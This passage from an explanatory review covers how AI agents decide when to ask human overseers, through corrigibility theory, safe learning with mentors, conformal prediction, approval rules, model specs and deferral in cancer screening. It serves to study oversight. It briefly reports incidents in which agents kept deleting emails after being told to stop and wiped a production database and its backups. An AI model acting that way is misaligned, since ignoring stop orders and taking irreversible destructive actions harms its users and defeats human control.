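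*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five separate objectives: deference, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. The paper proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game. It also proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation over many steps when the agent has learned each objective only approximately.

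In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask a human. The off-switch game is a special case of this model. The agent's reason to ask comes from the rewards it learned from, so it can have a reason to ask even if it is certain what the human wants.

These designs give up the main attraction of the off-switch game, which is that the agent defers because deferring serves the human. In the file game, an agent that ranked deference first would wait whether the code was legacy or modern. If it couldn't explain which kind it had, the average payoff would fall from 1.75 to 1. If the designers of the self-driving car named its passenger as the overseer, the car would stop whenever the toddler told it to.

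## Asking whenever an error could not be undone

In the approaches described so far, an agent uses its own estimates to decide whether to ask. Some researchers think it should not rely on those estimates when a mistake could not be undone. They prefer a mathematical guarantee that limits how often the agent goes wrong, or a fixed rule that it must always refer certain actions to a person.

The deletion example shows the difficulty. As shown earlier, the agent should delete the folder without asking only if its confidence is above 1 − c/L. With the cost of asking, c, at 1, this threshold rises towards certainty as the loss from a mistake, L, grows:

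| Loss from a mistake | Confidence needed to delete without asking | Error-free cases needed to confirm that confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 3,000,000 |

The last column uses the statistical rule of thumb that after n cases without an error, one can be about 95% sure that the error rate is below 3/n. Checking an agent's 99.99% figure would therefore take about 30,000 comparable folders without an error, and hardly any agent will see that many.

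A small error in these probabilities can change whether the agent should ask. Suppose a mistake loses 10,000 and the agent is 99.99% confident that deleting the folder is right. It values deleting at about 9, the same as asking. If it is right only 99.9% of the time, deleting is worth slightly less than zero, while asking is still worth about 9.

A defender of expected value can correctly reply that the formula leads to the right decision when the numbers are right, since 99.9% is below the threshold in the table. The dispute is over whether anyone should rely on the numbers. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't settle this dispute, because almost any action has a tiny chance of doing irreparable harm, so the agent would have to ask even before opening a file.

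### Risks that multiply

An agent seldom takes only one risky action. If each of 1,000 deletions has a 99.9% chance of doing no irreparable harm, the chance that all of them do none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, each deletion would need about a 99.999% chance of doing no irreparable harm.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build a theory of learning on this multiplication. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle's crash. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, their word for the overseer. If it asks, it hands that round's choice of action to the mentor. A round's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding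 a catastrophe in all the rounds.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. If these are 0.99 and 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Standard theories of online learning add payoffs up instead, and require only that the average regret per round fall to zero. By that standard, an agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds is doing very well. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so that the share of rounds in which it asks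 for help approaches zero too.

In general, no agent can do both. If an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, there are provably cases in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range divides into equal sections. In every section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a slight risk. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others. The risk of the wrong action peaks in the middle of the section, and narrower sections have lower peaks.

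Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, the peak risk is 1 in 20,000, and the agent asks 1,000 times. In at least 90% of the sections, the agent never asks and can only guess. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices there, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to 11.25, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that the agent would stay safe 88% of the time. The proof therefore makes the number of sections grow more slowly than the number of rounds, but faster than the number of questions.

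### When the mentor's behaviour has a pattern

The agent can succeed if the mentor's *policy*, which assigns an action to each situation, follows a pattern that the agent can learn. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor deletes any folder that nobody has opened for a certain number of days, but doesn't know the number. If the mentor deletes a folder that has been unopened for 200 days, the agent can infer that the mentor would also delete one unopened for 300 days. Each answer narrows the range of possible cutoffs. The sections in the impossibility proof have no such pattern.

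The *VC dimension* is a standard measure of how much pattern there is. It is the largest number of situations for which a class of policies includes every combination of two actions. For the cutoffs it is 1, because no cutoff would delete the 200-day folder and keep the 300-day one. In the impossibility proof it equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of asking both fall to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations arrive with some randomness. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, their theorem requires the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, to be finite.

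They also assume *local generalization*, meaning that what the mentor would do in a similar situation is almost as safe in this one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ λ · distance(x, x′)

for some fixed number λ, which the agent doesn't need to know.

The algorithm has two parts. A method called Hedge keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In randomly chosen rounds, the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and considers the action that policy recommends.

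Before taking an action, the agent searches its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the present one, the agent asks the mentor. This check limits how dangerous each of the agent's mistakes can be, while Hedge limits their number.

Because of the check, an agent that has put nearly all its weight on one policy will still ask about a folder unlike any it has seen, whereas an agent using only a confidence threshold might not. The agent also doesn't need the list of possible worlds, with a probability for each, that earlier work on the problem relied on.

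The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on the rate of asking over T rounds shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With one number, a million rounds bring this factor down to 10%. With ten numbers, a million rounds bring it only to 72%, and reaching 10% would take 10^42 rounds. These are upper limits, so an agent may ask much less often in practice. Still, the theorem seems more useful as a proof that safe learning is possible than as a forecast of how often an agent tidying a drive would need to ask.

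The result is also relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor will be about as careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can act as a nearly safe mentor for it.

The similarity assumption looks harder to satisfy. Two folders may have similar names, sizes and dates while one contains the only copy of the company's accounts. The assumption can still hold if the description of a situation includes whether another copy exists. But if the agent's measure of similarity leaves that out, the agent will treat the accounts as familiar and delete them without asking.

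### When actions change what comes next

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may be useless. For example, it could avoid deleting the wrong folder by never deleting anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to environments where the agent must also get its work done and where its actions affect which situations it meets later.

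Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try one, and it can't undo that choice. A mentor who knows which action is which can solve the problem with one answer.

The example also shows a weakness in some earlier guarantees, which compared the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reached. Under those guarantees, an agent that chose the bad action would count as successful, because nothing it did afterwards could make a difference. The 2025 paper defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward from the starting point minus the agent's, so the bad choice counts in full.

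The proof starts with any learning algorithm that works when mistakes are recoverable and the agent sees the right answer every round. The researchers convert this into an algorithm in which the agent sees the right answer only when it asks, then add the check for unfamiliar situations so that it avoids catastrophe. Finally, they prove that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general will also earn a high reward in these irreversible environments, with no further changes.

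The agent that never deletes anything avoids catastrophe only where doing nothing is safe, so it isn't a counterexample to this surprising last step. To be as safe as the mentor whatever the dangers turn out to be, an algorithm presumably has to act much as the mentor would, and then it will get about as much done.

The agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both fall to zero, even if it never sees the same situation twice and can never restart. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such proof for an unknown environment with unlimited possible situations. The limit on regret again gets much weaker as the number of values used to describe each situation grows.

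### An agent that plans for the worst

The agent described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) considers what might go wrong in a situation, whereas the similarity check depends on measuring how unfamiliar the situation is. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and selects the most probable ones, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. For each plan, it finds the expected reward under the selected model that is worst for that plan. It then picks the plan for which this reward is highest.

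Suppose the agent has three models of what happens if it deletes the folder, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Probability | Value of deleting | Value of leaving the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the folder | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Somebody needs it | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Deleting it breaks the whole drive | 0.01 | 0 | 0.6 |

With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first model and prefers to delete the folder. With β at 0.95, it considers the first two. The worst case for deleting is now 0.1, so it prefers to leave the folder.

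The agent then decides whether to hand over to its mentor. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by its beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It hands over if this is greater than its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. It also hands over whenever its worst-case value is zero, meaning that every plan it has could end in disaster.

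Suppose β is 0.95, the agent is sure that the mentor would delete the folder, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The agent draws the first model with probability 0.9, and the mentor's 0.8 then exceeds the agent's 0.6 by 0.2. The random amount is below 0.2 with probability 0.1, so the agent hands over to the mentor with probability 0.09. Otherwise it leaves the folder alone. Pessimism makes the agent cautious, and it asks mainly when the mentor might do much better than its own safe plan.

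Cohen and Hutter prove that with enough pessimism, the agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before. Designers don't have to recognise the event or know how to describe it. For a given event E, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The number c compares this with the probability it initially gives to a copy of the true model in which all reward stops forever once E happens.

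The proof depends on that copy. Until E happens, the copy predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers, so any plan that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or hands over to the mentor.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long time at the start can make w much larger. Raising w to 0.9 would lower the required β to about 0.99999.

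Despite its caution, such an agent performs at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and its probability of asking falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns twice as much reward. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

These results don't bound how long the agent takes to reach that level, and running the agent exactly is computationally infeasible except with very simple models. Plaut and colleagues avoided this approach for that reason, but they think abandoning it would be premature.

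The theorem also protects only against events that have never happened before. If the mentor has ever deleted a folder that somebody needed, the guarantee no longer covers deleting needed folders. Helpful events can be unprecedented too, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid introducing a better filing system for the same reason that it would avoid wiping the drive.

### Setting the threshold from data

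*Conformal prediction* is a more practical way to get a guarantee. This statistical method turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's next step.

The language model writes four possible steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε, and collects N example scenarios in which the right option is known. For each scenario, the program calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets q to the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. In a new situation, the program keeps every option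 with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the model gave the right option these probabilities in nine examples: 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. Each example's score is one minus its probability. For a failure rate of 20%, the cutoff is the eighth-lowest score, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.30.

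Suppose somebody tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the values are 0.65 and 0.25, only the plastic bowl stays in the set and the robot goes ahead, even though the model is only 65% confident.

This method works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any position among theirs. At least 80% of the time, it is therefore no higher than the eighth-lowest of their nine scores, and in those cases the set contains the right option. A poorly calibrated model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In one test by Ren and colleagues, the robot reached its 85% target with both Google's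 PaLM 2 and OpenAI's weaker GPT-3.5, but it needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5.

A task with several steps needs a further adjustment because the robot's early actions affect what it sees later. The researchers score each whole sequence by the lowest confidence assigned to any of its correct steps, so the guarantee covers the complete task.

They used 400 examples for calibration and tested the method on real robots, with these results:

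| Task | Method | Chose a correct plan | Completed the task | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Uncalibrated sets | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Uncalibrated sets | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | 0% |

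The uncalibrated method added options in order of confidence until their combined probability passed a fixed threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold to match KnowNo's success rate, and KnowNo asked fewer questions. In the kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks, because its guarantee covers only the choice of plan and the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

These language models are old, and the robot needed human help in most tasks. In the food-sorting test, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions and relax the assumptions. In 2024, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had the language model use similar past examples to reason about an instruction's ambiguity before applying conformal prediction. The same year, Michelle Zhao and colleagues developed a version that keeps adjusting its threshold using occasional human feedback,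 so it can respond when the person's behaviour changes.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the calibration examples. It doesn't cover a robot calibrated in an office kitchen and then moved to a chemistry laboratory, or an agent calibrated on one company's files and then used on another's. The guarantee also requires the person to answer correctly, which Ren and colleagues assume, and they list human error as future work.

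The guarantee also covers only the average over all tasks. Suppose 90 of every 100 tasks are harmless and 10 are dangerous. A robot that gets every harmless task right and every dangerous one wrong succeeds 90% of the time, so it meets a target of 85%. This is a serious limitation when errors can't be undone, because the cases that matter most may be a small part of the average. One remedy is to calibrate separately on dangerous cases, but then somebody has to identify them and collect enough examples.

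Low failure rates also require a lot of data. With nine examples and a failure rate of 1%, the formula requires the tenth-lowest score, but there are only nine, so the robot has to keep every option and always ask. A 1% failure rate requires at least 99 examples, and 0.01% requires 9,999. At the confidence levels in the table at the start of this section, conformal prediction needs about as much experience as checking the agent's confidence directly.

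### Rules that ignore confidence

The simplest way to avoid relying on the agent's estimates is to list the actions that always need a person's approval. OpenAI's rule, for example, is that Operator should seek approval before submitting an order. The consultancy Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) argues for basing such lists on whether an action can be undone.

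Suppose an agent has to ask before every permanent deletion, and a wrong deletion is 100 times as bad as the interruption of a question. The rule is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise be wrong more than 1% of the time, however confident it is. If it would be wrong 2% of the time, asking 1,000 questions prevents 20 wrong deletions on average, which together would be as bad as 2,000 interruptions. The rule is most useful when the agent is overconfident, because that is when a calculation based on the agent's own probabilities works worst. Overseers can also predict which actions the agent won't take without asking, and auditors can check afterwards whether it followed the rule.

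The rule is independent of the agent's judgment only if something other than the agent enforces it. Lambert (2026) argues in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* that an instruction in a prompt isn't enough, because the model weighs it against everything else it has learned and may lose it in a long conversation. He cites two incidents from 2026. In February, an agent began mass-deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. In April, a company founder said that a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus had deleted his firm's production database and all its backups with a single command. Lambert's own assistant has the approval step in its harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools, so the model can't skip it.

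OpenAI has built something similar into its always-on agents, called dots. Users can set their own rules for what the agents may do, and a separate check runs before the agents act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

### Developers' documents and the law

The documents that describe how models should behave leave much more to judgment. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In March 2026, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* said agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

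OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm still involves firm safety boundaries, but also accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences.

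The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects has moved from the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Other changes make the rules stricter. Models must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test, and they must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. They should also check with users who might not endorse a request after thinking it over.

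Moving the side-effects principle makes some sense if agents ask in order to respect what the user wants, because a user with backups may reasonably tell an agent to stop asking about deletions. It makes less sense if they ask in order to prevent irreparable harm, since that user may be wrong about the backups. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it has little practical effect, given what users could already do.

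Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's constitution, tells Claude to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. The version published in January 2026 also discusses long autonomous tasks. It acknowledges that waiting for a human can take a lot of time and encourages Claude to keep working productively where it can, for instance by making its choices reversible. But it advises special caution about destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before one. This is close to the value-of-information view, with a strong presumption in favor of asking before destructive actions. The constitution also contains a few absolute rules, such as never helping to create biological weapons, but these forbid actions outright instead of referring them to a person.

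Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision.

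The one exception is remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Whatever the system's confidence level, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exemptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Where fixed rules fail

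Lawmakers and developers have good reasons to use fixed rules sparingly. A rule can't account for details its author didn't foresee. If the agent would be wrong about only one folder in 10,000, the 1,000 questions in the earlier example would still cause a loss of 1,000 but prevent an expected loss of only 10. The agent could list all the folders in one message to save the overseer time. But people who receive many requests tend to approve them without much thought, so the rule would then protect very little.

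An approval rule can also fail to cover the dangerous action. Requiring approval for every "delete" command would not have saved Nick Davidov's photos, since by his account the agent was renaming a folder. Requiring approval for any command that changes a file would have saved them, but it would also have interrupted nearly everything else the agent did.

Whether an action can be undone often depends on facts that aren't visible in the command. A deleted database can be restored if there is a recent backup on another system, but not if the same command also deleted the backups. If the agent has to judge what is reversible, a rule based on reversibility still depends on the agent's estimates. An overconfident agent may be as wrong about whether an action can be undone as about whether the action is correct.

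Waiting for approval can do irreparable harm. An agent that notices an intruder copying customer records at night may have minutes to disconnect the server, and no one will answer before morning. The theories of Plaut and colleagues and of Cohen and Hutter don't cover this case, because they assume a mentor is always available. A rule can make an exception for emergencies, but then the agent has to decide what counts as one.

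It is often best to replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. In the deletion example, the agent could move the folder to an archive for a month. Suppose this gains 9 if nobody needs the folder and loses 3 if somebody has to ask for it back. Archiving is then worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 7.8, compared with 8 for asking straight away. If the overseer is asleep and asking carries a penalty of 5, archiving is better than any plan that involves asking. Archiving also makes the accuracy of the agent's 90% estimate matter much less. If the true figure were only 70%, archiving would still be worth 5.4, while deleting would lose 23 on average.

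## Learning from past errors when to hand a decision over

In the off-switch game, whether an agent should leave a decision to the overseer depends on how often each would get it right. An organisation can estimate those rates from records of past cases that show what the machine chose, what the person chose and which choice was correct. *Learning to defer* means training a system on such records to decide who should handle each new case.

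### Declining to answer

The idea began with programs that recognise patterns such as printed characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out when such a program should refuse to answer.

Suppose a program loses 1 for a wrong answer and t for refusing to answer. If it answers, its expected loss is one minus the probability of its most likely answer, so it should refuse when that probability is below 1 − t. For example, if the loss from passing a smudged digit to a clerk is a twentieth of the loss from misreading it, the program should answer only when it is at least 95% sure. No other rule with the same error rate refuses fewer cases.

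This is the threshold of 1 − c/L from the deletion example, with the loss from a mistake, L, set to 1. It too relies on the program's probabilities. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto show that Chow's rule is not optimal when those probabilities contain errors, and they propose a separate threshold for each class. A program that is overconfident about sevens but not about threes could then use a higher threshold for sevens.

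Chow's rule also gives every refusal the same cost, as if whoever takes over were equally good at every case.

### Keeping a case that the human finds harder

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced Chow's fixed penalty for handing over a case with the loss expected from the human who would decide it. Their example is a program that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the program should make the prediction itself, despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues prove that Chow's approach is the special case in which the human's loss is constant.

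Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a version for any number of possible answers. With a cost of asking, the loss of the whole system is

L = average of { (1 − r) · [machine wrong] + r · ([human wrong] + c) }

Here r is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if the machine decides. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and c is the cost of asking as a fraction of the loss from a mistake. The system minimises this loss by handing over whenever

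P(human right | x) − c ≥ P(machine right | x)

where x is everything the machine can observe about the case. The human may know more than x. The machine doesn't need to know what she knows, only how often she is right about cases that look like this one.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to keep or delete folders of three equally common kinds. It loses 1 point for wrongly keeping or wrongly deleting a folder, and 0.05 points for asking the overseer.

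| Kind of folder | Machine right | Overseer right | Overseer's figure minus the cost | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 98% | 97% | 92% | Machine |
| Her team's projects | 70% | 95% | 90% | Overseer |
| Files from a retired accounting system | 65% | 55% | 50% | Machine |

The machine does worst on the accounting files, but the overseer never used that system and does little better than guessing. Chow's rule, with its threshold at 95%, would send her both the projects and the accounting files, for an average loss of 0.207 per folder. If the machine keeps the accounting files and sends her only the projects, the loss falls to 0.157. The loss would be 0.223 if the machine decided everything and 0.227 if the overseer did.

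A person can also make worse decisions about some groups than others. Madras and colleagues argue that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased machine should defer to the doctor less often on that group's cases. They tested this with simulated decision-makers, some biased or inconsistent, and found that learning to defer made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both.

### Training a system to follow the rule

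A neural network learns by small adjustments, each in the direction that lowers its loss. This doesn't work with the loss above because it counts mistakes. A small adjustment usually changes no decision, so the count stays the same until a decision flips, and then it jumps. The count therefore doesn't show which direction to adjust in, and finding its minimum by other means is computationally hard.

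Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that leads to the same decisions when it reaches its minimum. Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating "hand over" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary answers and handing over, and its loss on each training case is

−log p(correct answer) − [human right] · log p(hand over)

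If the human got the case wrong, the second term is zero and the model learns only the correct answer. If she got it right, giving more probability to handing over also lowers the model's loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is *consistent*, meaning that a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would learn the optimal rule.

Suppose a folder should be kept with probability 0.6 and deleted with probability 0.4, and the overseer is right about such folders 80% of the time. At the minimum, the model divides each of these three numbers by 1.8, which is one plus the overseer's rate of being right. It gives 0.33 to keeping, 0.22 to deleting and 0.44 to handing over, so it hands over. If she were right only half the time, the divisor would be 1.5 and the outputs 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so the machine would decide to keep the folder. (These figures leave out the cost of asking, which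 Mozannar and Sontag say is easy to add.)

A simpler method is to train one model to answer and another to predict whether the human will be right, then hand the decision over when the human is more likely to be right than the first model. With flexible models and unlimited data, this is also optimal. Mozannar and Sontag object that a limited model will waste capacity on cases the human would handle anyway. In their example, the model can only separate answers with a straight line, and the cases fall into two groups. The human is perfect on the larger group, which no straight line separates well. A model trained alone on both groups fits neither, but one trained with the human's record can leave the larger group to the human and fit the smaller one.

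The gain depends on that human. A machine trained this way has never learned to handle the larger group, so if she leaves and her replacement is poor at those cases, the machine won't handle them well either.

### A probability above 100%

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) shows that a model trained with the surrogate loss can imply that the human is right more than 100% of the time. In theory, the human's accuracy is p divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to handing over. In the first folder case above, 0.44 divided by 0.56 gives about 80%, which is correct. But training doesn't keep p below one half, and a p of 0.6 implies an accuracy of 150%.

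In a test on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. The model's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. Capping the estimates at 100% still left an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between the estimated and actual accuracy, with the estimates too high.

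Such a model may still hand over the right cases, because that depends only on which of its outputs is largest. Its errors matter when a decision depends on the estimated probability itself. Suppose the clinic is busy today, so handing a case to the doctor carries a penalty of 0.1. If the machine is 85% likely to be right and the doctor is 90% likely to be, the machine should keep the case, since 0.90 − 0.1 is less than 0.85. But if the model put the doctor's chance of being right at 100%, the case would go to her, since 1.00 − 0.1 is more than 0.85.

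Verma and Nalisnick fix this by training a separate yes-or-no estimate for each possible answer, and another for whether the human will be right. Each estimate is built to lie between 0 and 1. The average gap fell to 3.01 points, the loss remained consistent, and in their experiments accuracy was about the same or better. The model's probabilities for the possible answers no longer add up to 1, but that seems a minor drawback, since the deferral rule uses only the largest of them.

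### Evidence from medical screening

Cancer screening suits this approach because clinics keep the images, the radiologists' decisions and the eventual diagnoses. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built CoDoC, a small add-on program for an existing diagnostic AI, and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023.

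CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score, so it suits hospitals that cannot modify a licensed product. From past cases, it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, then defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they do better. The data used to fit the UK version had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers, so few that many different ranges would have looked equally good. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which narrows the choice to one range and makes that range more likely to work on new cases.

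The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. CoDoC could defer to that whole process.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
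| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC also saved about 1.4 human readings per case. But the test was retrospective. The researchers calculated what CoDoC would have done with mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015, so no radiologist worked alongside it.

The researchers also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using AI systems from five manufacturers. CoDoC significantly reduced false alarms for three of the five. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral rule based on the AI's confidence score could have made a significant improvement. Learning when to defer helps only if the AI's score gives some sign of which cases the human would handle better.

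Prospective studies, which follow patients from the time of screening, have since tested related ways of dividing the work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) describes the largest, PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023. The software rated 56.7% of exams clearly unsuspicious and labelled them "normal". It rated 1.5% highly suspicious and alerted any radiologist who had just judged one of these unsuspicious. It showed no assessment of the rest. Radiologists still read every exam and made every decision.

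With AI support, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But PRAIM was observational, and radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the software. Some used it to get through the exams labelled normal, then switched to their old program for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this statistically. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 with AI support and 6.0 without it.

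PRAIM also gives a rough idea of how much time humans need to check the cases a machine is sure about. In the AI-supported group, the software labelled 154,891 exams as normal, and radiologists found 20 cancers among them. At an average of 39 seconds per reading and two readings per exam, that is roughly 170 hours of reading for each cancer found, not counting the consensus conferences for 8,032 of these exams. Eisemann and colleagues later calculated that if nobody had read the exams labelled normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. This result is hypothetical, even though the study was prospective.

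The Swedish MASAI trial is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The software assigned each exam to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower.

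Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted cancers that came to light between screenings or within two years of the last one, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't show that fewer are missed. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. There were 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between or after screenings with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms.

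MASAI is good evidence that software can decide how much human attention a case needs. It did not test letting the software decide alone, because at least one radiologist was involved in every reading. The closest prospective evidence on that comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI and radiologists read the same exams. The review reports that AI alone would have detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which was within the trial's margin for being no worse.

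### When the people or the cases change

A rule learned from records fits the people and the period in those records. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of time in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They set the cutoff for Google's mammography system on data from 2016, then ran it at two British screening services in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

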